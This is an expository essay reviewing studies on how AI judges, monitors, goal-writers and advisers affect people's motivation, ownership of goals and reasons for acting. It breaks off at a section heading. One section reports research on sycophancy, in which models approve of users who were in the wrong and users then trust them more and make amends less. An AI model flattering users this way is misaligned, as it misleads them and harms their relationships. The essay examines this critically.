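In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied an activity that people do mainly because they value the result, like the Sunday call. They asked 2,280 Americans who were taking a paid survey whether they would also spend a few minutes helping a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages, then wrote a message encouraging people to donate to a local food bank.

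The researchers told some volunteers that "a group of people" would judge how effective their message was, and told others that an AI algorithm would. They also offered some volunteers one cent for each point the message scored, up to a dollar, and $10 if it was among the best 20. They timed the writing without telling the volunteers.

Pay increased effort. Volunteers judged by people wrote for an average of 294 seconds without pay and about 42 seconds longer when offered it. The offer did not significantly reduce the time they spent on an optional extra task, writing hashtags, or the amount they donated to the food bank. A week later, the researchers asked everyone to write a campaign slogan without pay, and those who had been offered pay before spent no less time on it. Pay did not crowd out effort, even after it ended, although a single payment of at most $11 is a mild test.

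Across all the volunteers, AI judgment cut writing time by about 23 seconds with pay and 7 seconds without, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Abel and colleagues had also planned to compare volunteers who were more and less committed to the cause. They measured commitment by how strongly volunteers thought the government should prioritise food shortages. Among the less committed half, AI judgment cut writing time by 40 seconds with pay and 36 seconds without, or 12% to 14%. It also cut the time that unpaid volunteers in this half spent on the hashtags by 16%. Among the more committed half, AI judgment had no detectable effect on writing time or message quality.

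Self-perception theory and the signalling model would both predict this pattern. A runner who cares deeply about their sister may be similarly protected from losing motivation. However, the finding is only that committed volunteers judged by AI were no less motivated than others judged by people. Both kinds of judge might have raised or lowered the volunteers' effort by the same amount.

Writing time is also an imperfect measure of a person's own motivation. Abel (2025) registered the experiment in *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation* as a test of intrinsic motivation, but the volunteers were writing for a judge who had not yet given a verdict, so their writing time was not a free-choice measure.

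### Doubts about the AI's competence

The volunteers rated the AI as less fair, less transparent and, above all, less able to identify effective messages than human judges. Someone who thinks the judge can't recognise a good message has little reason to polish one, so they might write less even if they care about the food bank as much as ever.

Abel and colleagues estimated how much of the effect these doubts explain. They used a mediation analysis, which compares the effect of AI judgment before and after allowing for how competent people thought the judge was. Among the less committed volunteers without pay, the loss of writing time shrank from about 41 seconds to 31. Doubts about competence therefore account for roughly

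(41 − 31) / 41 ≈ 24%

of the loss. Abel and colleagues call this the primary mechanism, but it is primary only among the three perceptions they measured. About three-quarters of the loss remains unexplained. They attribute the rest to a motivational cost of AI judgment, which is plausible, but an unexplained remainder could have many causes. The 24% is uncertain too, because volunteers who had made little effort may have justified this by doubting the AI.

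The researchers also tried to make the AI's standards seem more human. They told another unpaid group, truthfully, that the AI had instructions to consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. These volunteers were 22 percentage points more likely than others judged by AI to expect it to reward emotional language and anecdotes. But they did not consider it any more competent or fair, or write for longer. Describing an AI coach's standards in warmer terms may likewise do little to change how people respond to it.

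Before asking for slogans in the follow-up, Abel and colleagues told volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median. Among unpaid volunteers with below-median messages, those judged by AI spent about 13 seconds (roughly a fifth) less on their slogans than those judged by people. Abel and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but the 95% confidence interval based on their figures runs from about 28 seconds less to 2 seconds more. There was no significant difference among volunteers told they had scored above the median. This is weak evidence that criticism from an AI is more discouraging than the same criticism from people.

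### Monitoring by algorithms

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked university students to think of ideas for a theme park during a video call and told them that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone. Those monitored by the AI came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a person.

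In that experiment, the research assistant spoke to the students but the AI sent text, so Schlund and Zitek ran another in which both kinds of monitor stayed in the call throughout and sent the same written message. The gap narrowed, but students monitored by the AI still produced fewer ideas, averaging 6.2 compared with 7.7. They also felt less autonomy, averaging 3.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6.

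Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that people who feel less autonomy will lose interest. But Schlund and Zitek found that feeling less autonomy explained why students complained about the monitoring, not why they produced fewer ideas. Some students complained that the AI was inaccurate or had interrupted their thinking, which might be why they produced fewer ideas.

The purpose of monitoring may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm does it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed their calls. When the aim was to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm (2.49) than under a person (2.85). When the aim was to help them develop, expected autonomy did not differ significantly between the algorithm (3.18) and the person (3.03). Switching the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to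 development raised expected autonomy nearly twice as much as replacing the evaluating algorithm with a person.

These people were only imagining a job, but the result supports the distinction between informational and controlling feedback. Schlund and Zitek apply the distinction to a smartwatch, whose step count should feel less constraining when it helps someone reach their own goal than when it is used to decide an insurance discount. They also cite earlier research in which people felt more autonomous when an algorithm tracked them and gave the feedback itself than when a human gave it. A runner who is embarrassed by slow times might therefore prefer an AI coach to a human one, as long as nobody else sees the results.

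### Adapting to an AI judge

An AI judge can also change how people work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a human judge (251 characters against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10% for those who expected a human, which suggests they used outside help, such as a chatbot, more often.

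Almog and colleagues conclude that captions written for ChatGPT were worse, because both ChatGPT and human graders gave them lower marks than the other group's captions of the same length. Adjusting for length is debatable, since the choice of judge also affected length. Without the adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. The changes in length, time and pasting are clearer than any change in quality.

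People judged by a human also expected to be happier about a high score, apart from the money, than people judged by ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). If people care less about an AI's approval, that approval may motivate them less than a person's would, and it may be less likely to become their reason for acting.

In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI, rather than a person, would assess them. Most of the studies concerned applications for jobs, college places or membership of a research pool. The participants seem to have been guessing what the AI would reward. When the researchers asked them to think of reasons why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, the shift disappeared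 and reversed slightly.

Applicants may give the answer they think an AI will favour without changing their values. But a runner who describes their training to an assistant every day might emphasise minutes and targets because they assume it gives the most weight to those. Self-perception theory suggests they could eventually believe their own description. Goergen and colleagues did not test this, and their participants had a practical incentive to impress the AI, which the runner lacks.

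### The same kind of feedback with a human label

Comparisons between AI and human feedback are often unfair because the feedback itself differs. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, avoided this by having one AI model write all the feedback from the same instructions. Their 148 participants followed an online tutorial on making pictures with code and received comments after each of its four modules. Two groups received comments labelled as AI, one after five seconds and the other after a minute. A third group also waited a minute, but the researchers falsely told them that a human teaching assistant had written the comments.

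The delay matters because people normally wait longer for a human reply than for an AI one. Participants who waited a minute for AI feedback wrote more complex code than those who got it after five seconds (*d* = 0.55), perhaps because they used the pause to think. They did not spend significantly longer on the task.

Of the 50 people whose feedback was labelled as human, 27 believed the label or were unsure. Those 27 spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 for people who waited equally long for AI feedback (*d* = 0.61). The *p*-value of 0.013 narrowly missed the threshold of 0.01, which Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five behaviours. The 27 also reported the most interest in the task, averaging 4.52, compared with 4.22 and 4.37 in the two AI groups.

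The 23 who did not believe the label spent less time on the task (*d* = 0.70) and wrote less complex code (*d* = 0.77) than people who knew that their feedback came from an AI, and their average interest rating was only 3.83. About a quarter of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% of the other groups. They were much less likely than those who believed it to agree that they would have made the same effort without a reviewer. Morris and Maes suggest that these people felt deceived and withdrew.

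However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to believe the label, and they asked about belief only at the end. Someone who was enjoying the tutorial may have been readier to believe that a person was helping. It is safer to compare everyone who received the human label with everyone who received the AI label. The average interest rating for all 50 people with the human label was

(27 × 4.52 + 23 × 3.83) / 50 ≈ 4.20

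which is no higher than in either AI group. The differences in time also nearly cancel out, since the believers gained about as much as the disbelievers lost. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that a human label increases interest on average. In an earlier study, Morris and Maes had found much larger effects on time and effort (*d* = 0.88 to 1.56), but without the control for delay.

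In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), a human tutored 27 computer science students in two text chats, one labelled as human and the other as AI. Students' ratings of enjoyment, support for their autonomy and connection with the tutor did not differ significantly between the two chats after correction for multiple comparisons, though a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its encouragement artificial. The tutor labelled as human motivated some students to work harder but made others anxious about mistakes.

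Vu and colleagues also describe an older study in which some students discounted praise they thought came from a computer, because they assumed the computer gave everyone the same praise. Bénabou and Tirole expect indiscriminate praise to lose credibility in this way.

### Approval and the wish to make amends

Approval can displace a person's reasons too. Suppose the runner snapped at their sister on Sunday and now wants to apologise because they hurt someone they love. They describe the argument to an assistant, which replies that they were tired and had every right to be honest. If the runner accepts this, they may love their sister as much as before but decide that their reason for apologising doesn't apply. Criticism might have led them to apologise, but out of guilt.

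Bénabou and Tirole's idea of self-signalling suggests another way this could happen. If people apologise partly to see themselves as good, an assistant that tells them they are already good gives them that satisfaction without the apology.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of approval. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, the AI approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models approved of the poster's conduct in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so current rates may differ.

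Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an approving or a disapproving AI over eight turns. The table compares the people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

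| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. These letters are better evidence than a rating, but they don't show what people would do in a real relationship weeks later.

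After the live chats, people rated the approving AI's answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A company that wants users to return therefore has an incentive to keep its assistant agreeable, even if users' relationships suffer. Users' approval ratings in real conversations could create a similar incentive.

Knowing that the adviser is a machine does not seem to protect users from its flattery. In Stanford (2026), the university's account of the research, senior author Dan Jurafsky notes that users already know that models flatter them. Yet participants often described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its approval affected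 their judgment just as much. Changing the tone to sound warmer or more mechanical made no significant difference to their judgment either.

One possible explanation is that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An assistant that talked only about the runner's tiredness would draw attention away from the sister, who is the runner's reason for apologising.

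However, Cheng and colleagues did not measure people's reasons, and they compared approval only with disapproval. They explain that they left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that received no advice, so the 10% difference after the live chats could mean that approval made people less willing to make amends, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. Some participants may also have been in the right, and for them an apology prompted by the disapproving AI would not obviously be an improvement.

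### AI feedback compared with none

The other experiments have the same gap. In the study by Abel and colleagues, the less committed unpaid volunteers wrote for about 288 seconds for a human judge and 252 for an AI. This result is equally consistent with judgment increasing their effort or reducing it. If they would have written for 230 seconds with no judge, both kinds of judgment increased their effort, and the AI increased it less. If they would have written for 320 seconds, both reduced it, and the AI reduced it more.

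Deci's early experiments on rewards included an unrewarded group for comparison, but only one of the recent experiments described here, by Goergen and colleagues, included a group that nobody assessed. In it, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approached tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor.

The difference between AI and human assessment was 0.25, while the difference between AI assessment and no assessment was 0.43. Comparing AI only with human judges would therefore have missed about two-fifths of the change. However, Goergen and colleagues treat the comparison with the unassessed group as exploratory, and it concerns how people described themselves, not how interested they were or why they acted.

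Two other kinds of study come close to the missing comparison. Almog and colleagues mention research on professional tennis, where AI began to check umpires' decisions that nobody had formally assessed before. The number and type of umpires' mistakes changed, but mistakes are not a measure of motivation. Vu and colleagues cite studies that compared teaching with and without AI. Students taught with AI reported more autonomy and competence, but their sense of connection with others improved much less. Besides judging work, AI can explain material and answer questions, so these benefits may have little to do with its feedback.

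Morris and Maes also found that participants felt similarly watched and judged whether they thought the comments came from an AI or a person. They suggest that detailed personal feedback may create this feeling whatever its source. If so, telling the runner that "it's only software" would not relieve the pressure of a nightly review, and comparing AI coaches with human ones would not reveal that pressure. A fourth group that completed the tutorial without comments would have shown whether the feedback made people feel watched, and whether it made them more or less interested in coding.

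## Experiments in which AI gives advice or writes people's goals

An assistant can influence people before they have done anything for it to judge, by telling them what to do or writing the goal they will later be measured against. Suppose the runner asks for help setting goals for the new year, and the assistant writes, "I will run five kilometres three times a week until 31 March, and phone my sister every Sunday for at least twenty minutes." The goal is sensible and concerns two things the runner already cares about, but the assistant chose the words and the numbers. The runner may therefore lack psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal, a text or a decision is one's own.

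### Goals written by the person or by AI

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, compared goals people wrote themselves with goals AI wrote for them. They recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions and asked each to write at least 100 words about what had been rewarding or frustrating in the past year. They then randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three SMART goals in the first person, which the person then had to retype word for word so that both groups did some typing.

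In the table, a positive *d* means a higher average among people who wrote their own goals.

| Measure | Own goals | AI's goals | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality by SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | +1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | +1.19 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | +1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | +0.62 |
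| Expected difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | +0.41 |

Another AI model scored the goals' quality, and human raters who checked 90 of them found a similar gap. Chi and colleagues had expected people to be at least as confident of success with the better-formed goals, but the goals made them less confident. Difficulty can't explain this, because people thought the AI's goals would be easier to achieve.

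The loss of ownership was also much larger than in the earlier research on AI-assisted writing that Chi and colleagues cite (*d* ≈ 0.21). They point out that an email serves its purpose once someone sends it, whereas a goal is useful only if the person acts on it.

Two weeks later, 332 people returned. They first wrote down what they remembered of their goals. Those who had written their own remembered more, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. They all then reread each goal and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards it. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

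People also didn't come to see the AI's goals as their own. The average ownership score in that group was 4.23 after two weeks, almost the same as at the start. Internalisation can take much longer than two weeks, but there was no sign that it had begun.

### How much ownership explains

Chi and colleagues draw on a theory by the management researcher Jon Pierce and others, in which people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it and getting to know it well. Writing a goal involves all three. Someone who receives a finished goal may agree with it without feeling that it is theirs. The runner might accept that Sunday calls matter but still think of the twenty minutes as the assistant's idea.

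Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference was due to lower ownership, as Abel and colleagues did for doubts about an AI judge. The part attributed to lower ownership is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

The indirect effect through ownership was 84% to 108% of the total effect on commitment, confidence and the other ratings in the first session. A share above 100% means that the difference remaining after allowing for ownership slightly favoured the AI's goals. The quality of the goals explained none of the differences in commitment, confidence or importance. However, people gave all these ratings within minutes, so a general dislike of the AI's goals could have lowered every one.

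The result for later action is more informative, because people rated their ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. Here the indirect effect was 0.41 and the direct effect 0.84, both in log-odds, a scale that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. Ownership therefore accounts for roughly

0.41 / (0.41 + 0.84) ≈ 33%

of the difference, and Chi and colleagues give 32%. Even this is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.02 to 0.81, so the true share could be close to nothing or more than half.

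AI authorship reduced people's sense of ownership, and the resulting loss of commitment was largest among people with low self-efficacy, who generally doubt that they can accomplish what they set out to do. The estimated loss was 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points for those one standard deviation above it, so it was about 55% larger for the less confident group. The loss was still considerable for people with high self-efficacy, and the difference between the groups explained only 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

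Chi and colleagues see a paradox here, because people who doubt themselves may be the most likely to ask an AI for help. Their experiment doesn't show who would ask, because they assigned the AI's goals at random. Someone who chooses to consult an assistant may also feel more ownership of its answer than someone who receives one without asking.

### Authorship or a poor fit

The AI's goals may have failed partly because they didn't match what people wanted. People reflected on the past year, and the instructions did not ask what they wanted from the next one, so GPT-5.2 had to guess from perhaps a paragraph. People who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves. Someone who wrote that work had been exhausting might have received a goal about leaving the office by six when they wanted a different job. They would then disown and ignore the goal, but they might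 have done the same with a badly chosen goal from a friend.

Ownership ratings varied much more among people with AI goals (standard deviation 1.90) than among those with their own (0.86), which is consistent with this. Perhaps only some people recognised themselves in what the AI wrote. To separate the effect of who wrote a goal from the effect of how well it fits the person, researchers could have everyone choose the same kind of goal in their own words, then have an AI write the final version for a random half. They could also give another group goals written by a human coach. Without such a group, the experiment shows the effect of receiving someone else's goals, which may have little to do with AI.

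The procedure was also unusually rigid, because people could not edit, reject or discuss the goals, which most assistants allow. Chi and colleagues argue that retyping the goals should, if anything, have made people feel more ownership of them. But copying out sentences that begin with "I will" while software checks every word could equally feel like a school punishment. Cognitive evaluation theory would predict that this reduces motivation, whoever wrote the sentences.

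The evidence on behaviour is also limited because people reported their own actions. It is easier to claim a concrete step towards "get fitter" than towards running five kilometres three times a week, so the AI's more specific goals may have made it harder to answer yes. About 29% of people did not return, but dropout is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 percentage points. The two groups lost similar proportions, and those who returned had started with similar ownership and commitment to those who did not.

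In this experiment, a well-written goal from outside did not readily become people's own reason for acting. They had no resolutions to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that AI crowded out an existing reason.

### Help with wording a goal

An assistant can instead help people improve a goal they have already chosen. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) tested this in December 2024 with 543 people in the United Kingdom, whose goals ranged from running a marathon to learning to program. Some read general advice, then typed a goal and a plan into what was effectively a form. Others used one of four chatbots. The simplest asked fixed questions, while the most elaborate used GPT-4o to offer examples and ask for missing details, such as a date.

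People's goals scored 3.62 out of 4 for specificity with the elaborate chatbot, compared with 2.15 with the form. The difference was larger for their plans, which scored 3.24 out of 4 with the chatbot and 0.85 with the form. Feedback on what people had written helped a great deal, but the AI's examples added little by themselves.

Yet people did not become more motivated. Those who used the elaborate chatbot had a weaker intention to act than those who used the form (averages of 5.22 and 5.87, *d* ≈ −0.53). Their average commitment was 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the form. Schimpf and colleagues report that the overall effect on commitment was not significant, but these averages and their spread imply a *d* of about −0.4, which would normally be significant in groups of more than 100. The safest conclusion is that the chatbot did not raise commitment and may have lowered it.

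Since people chose their own goals and typed their own answers, authorship can't be the whole explanation. The questions may have felt intrusive, or they may have shown people what their goals would require. Someone who likes the idea of "run more" may be less keen on "run at half past six every Tuesday morning". Schimpf and colleagues note that lower commitment could then be an advantage, because it might keep people from persisting with a goal that doesn't suit them. In that case the person has reconsidered the goal, which is different from outside pressure displacing their reasons. The experiment ended when people had set their goals, so it can't show whether chatbot users later did less.

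### Being answerable to a coach

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a second trial, which followed people for two weeks. The researchers asked 517 employed adults to set three goals for the coming month. A random third talked for about 22 minutes on average with Leon, an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. Another third answered written questions on similar topics, and the rest only entered their goals.

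The analysis covered the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to Leon reported average progress of 3.45, compared with 3.02 for people who had no support (*d* = 0.33). People who answered the written questionnaire averaged 3.34, which was not significantly different from either group. Much of the benefit may therefore come from thinking carefully about one's goals, with or without an AI. However, the comparison with the questionnaire may slightly understate Leon's effect. The questionnaire took at least 20 minutes and 53 people abandoned it, so those who finished may have been unusually persistent.

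Leon's clearest effect was to make people feel accountable for their progress. Leon's users agreed more strongly with statements such as "I felt that I would be held accountable" than people who had used the questionnaire (*d* = 0.43) or had no support (*d* = 0.68). Schimpf and colleagues conclude that accountability is what a conversation adds to written reflection. In their mediation analysis, accountability gave Leon a 0.15-point advantage over the questionnaire, but Leon's total advantage was only 0.11 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leon did make a significant difference compared with no support, but accountability did not significantly explain that difference.

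People who feel answerable to a coach could easily start acting so as not to disappoint it, which is a form of controlled motivation. The trial measured self-concordance, which might detect this. Self-concordance is how far people pursue a goal from interest or because they value it, minus how far they pursue it from guilt or outside pressure. The groups did not differ in self-concordance at the start or two weeks later. Leon therefore seems to have given people an extra reason to act without noticeably weakening their own. At the second session, people who felt more accountable had slightly lower self-concordance (a correlation of −0.15), but that could be because people with weaker reasons of their own rely more on a coach.

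Leon's instructions may have helped by telling it to put the user's priorities first, even those unrelated to work. About 40% of the goals in Leon's group were not about careers, compared with 13% among people with no support and 11% in the questionnaire group. People in Chi and colleagues' experiment had no such chance to change the subject with GPT-5.2. But the trials differed in many other ways, and the Leon trial also ended after two weeks, too early to see whether people kept going once nobody was likely to ask about their progress.

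### When AI does part of the work

In many activities, AI can now take over much more than writing the goal. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software engineering students who used AI throughout a term-long team project. Some relied on it until they could no longer understand their own code, which made them rely on it even more. These students described shame, frustration and a growing disconnection from the work, and some lost motivation. Others kept or regained control by learning the underlying technology, giving the AI smaller tasks and editing its plans before it wrote any code.

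An AI that does part of an activity poses a different threat from one that gives feedback. A coach that comments on a run adds a judgment, but the runner still does all the running. An AI that writes someone's code takes away part of the activity and the chance to become good at it, so there may be less left to enjoy. An assistant cannot run for someone, but it could write a birthday message to their sister. If they then felt less close to her, the cause might be that they had spent less time thinking about her, even though the assistant had not pressured or scored them.

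Cassee and colleagues used surveys and group discussions and had no comparison group, so they can't show that AI caused the loss of motivation. Deadlines and unfamiliar technology also pushed students to depend on AI. Their experience with measurement is still useful for studies of feedback, because standard survey questions did not reveal the problem. It emerged only when students described the project in their own words.

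### Whether people follow AI advice

Advice can change what people do even though it leaves the decision and the work to them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, with 2,302 people representative of the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal matter involving health, work or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

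Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies with GPT-4o and also received advice. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems reported following the advice.

The advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower than the control group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes discussing a problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to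 make changes may be more likely to follow advice and also to feel better for other reasons. Every group had a conversation with the AI, so the trial can't show whether that was better than having none.

People can follow advice for their own reasons, so following it isn't evidence that they have lost those reasons. A person who had meant to phone their sister for weeks might do so after an AI suggests it, out of the same affection as before. In the trial, the researchers did not ask people why they acted. They also relied on people's own reports, and some may have reported following the advice only because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it.

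A more recent experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed people making a donation decision with real money after they discussed it with an AI, discussed it with another person, or received no advice. Most studies of AI judgment lack a group without advice. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. People can evidently rate an adviser highly and still decide as they would have without advice, at least when the decision draws on values they already hold.

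### Advice that continues for days

A single conversation is a poor model of an assistant that comments every day. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The AI had access to earlier conversations with one group, had profiles of another group from a long questionnaire, and had no information about the third.

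In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days passed, considered it more competent and became slightly more willing to take its advice. People whose AI had a memory or knew nothing about them also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but people in the profile group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI with a ready-made profile seems more like a machine and so is a less natural substitute for a person, but they did not test this explanation.

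For the runner, this might be a more serious risk than a nagging reminder. Part of the reason to phone a sister is to talk things over with her, and an always-available assistant could replace that part of the call without ever mentioning her. But Akbulut and colleagues measured how comfortable people said they would be, not whom they actually asked. They also had no group that spent the five days without an AI, so some of the changes could come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

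The results on personalisation are mixed. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the AI access to personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the DeepMind study, both personalised versions made people less willing to take advice after the first session (*d* = −0.35 and −0.41). The version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions to sound personal may have put people off. Neither study tests Bénabou and Tirole's claim that a personalised prompt can reveal bad news about the recipient, because people had agreed to the conversations and had little reason to think the AI had singled them out.

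### From outside prompt to internal standard

In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied over four weeks whether a standard that begins as a prompt eventually becomes the person's own. They used AI self-modelling, which shows people a generated version of themselves doing well. The researchers put each participant's face on a video of a fitter person doing wall-sits or crunches. Participants watched it every day, then did each exercise until they could not continue. A control group received ordinary instructions.

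In an initial one-week study with 28 people, the videos improved performance at crunches, but motivational messages in a clone of the participant's voice had no reliable benefit. Some people found the voice funny or distracting. The four-week study therefore used only the videos. It began with 31 people and ended with 15.

People who watched the videos improved faster at first. After about two weeks their progress slowed, and by the fourth week the two groups were improving at similar rates. But the video group stayed ahead. Its improvement from the first day was an estimated 31 percentage points larger for wall-sits and 28 points larger for crunches. The video group's enjoyment rose to a peak around days five to seven, then fell back towards the control group's level. One participant said that treating the exercise "like a task totally dampened my enthusiasm".

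He and colleagues conclude that the video began as an outside prompt and became an internal standard, which kept people going after the novelty wore off. They base this on interviews and on two ratings that rose over the month: people's confidence in their ability to exercise and their wish to be like the figure in the video.

That doesn't establish internalisation. The videos never stopped, so there was no withdrawal test, and people may still have been responding to the daily prompt. Also, someone who trained harder in the first week could hold a wall-sit for longer in the fourth because their legs were stronger, even if their motivation had returned to normal.

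The growing wish to resemble the figure could also mean either that people had come to value fitness for themselves or that they felt worse about their bodies. Ryan and Deci would call the first identified regulation and the second introjected regulation, and both could keep someone exercising. One participant had roughly doubled their crunches and still felt that the standard in the video was out of reach. The researchers would have needed to test what people did after the video was withdrawn, and ask about their reasons, to tell the two apart.

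## What records of deployed assistants show

Researchers recruited the people in these experiments to talk to an AI, whereas records of ordinary use show what people ask of an assistant when nobody has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the assistant's judgments might be replacing the user's own. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to private conversations that outsiders can't check.

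### Distorted value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. They define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, which is close to the idea of a self-endorsed value. A user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

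A conversation has potential for value judgment distortion when the user lets the AI decide what is right or what matters. The runner would risk this by asking whether they owe their sister a call. A conversation has potential for action distortion when the user hands over actions that depend on their values, which the runner would risk by having the assistant write what to say to her.

The instructions for rating conversations include a test of whose values a piece of advice relies on. "Take the job because you said you value stability" relies on a value the user has stated. "Take the job because it pays more" assumes that money should come first, unless the user has already said so. By the same test, an assistant could suggest phoning a sister because the runner wants to stay close to her, or it could supply a new reason, that regular contact with family is good for sleep.

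### How often it happens

AI models analyzed the 1.5 million conversations, and no person read them. A small model first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion (of beliefs, value judgments and actions) and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI.

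To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on the same seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases. Agreement was lower for action distortion than for most of the other scales.

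Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case involving value judgments, someone might ask once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a date and get a firm yes. In a moderate case, someone might ask over eight messages whether they are selfish and should feel guilty about a conflict around their sister's wedding. In a severe case, someone might ask for verdicts on their divorce, parenting, career and finances, and say they trust the AI's judgment more than their own.

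If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, the severe rates would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day for value judgments and 17,000 for actions. But a check on 50 conversations can't show that such low rates are accurate. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for value judgment distortion to one in every 300 of the conversations that passed the first filter, those errors would make up about half of all the severe cases.

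The rates are low partly because many of the conversations had little to do with daily life. About 40% involved software development, where potential for distortion was rare. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those about health and wellness. Both figures are slightly higher in a chart in Anthropic's summary. For an assistant that mainly discusses a person's daily life, these two rates are a better guide than the overall rates, although they cover potential distortion of beliefs as well as of values and actions.

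### Permission, verdicts and scripts

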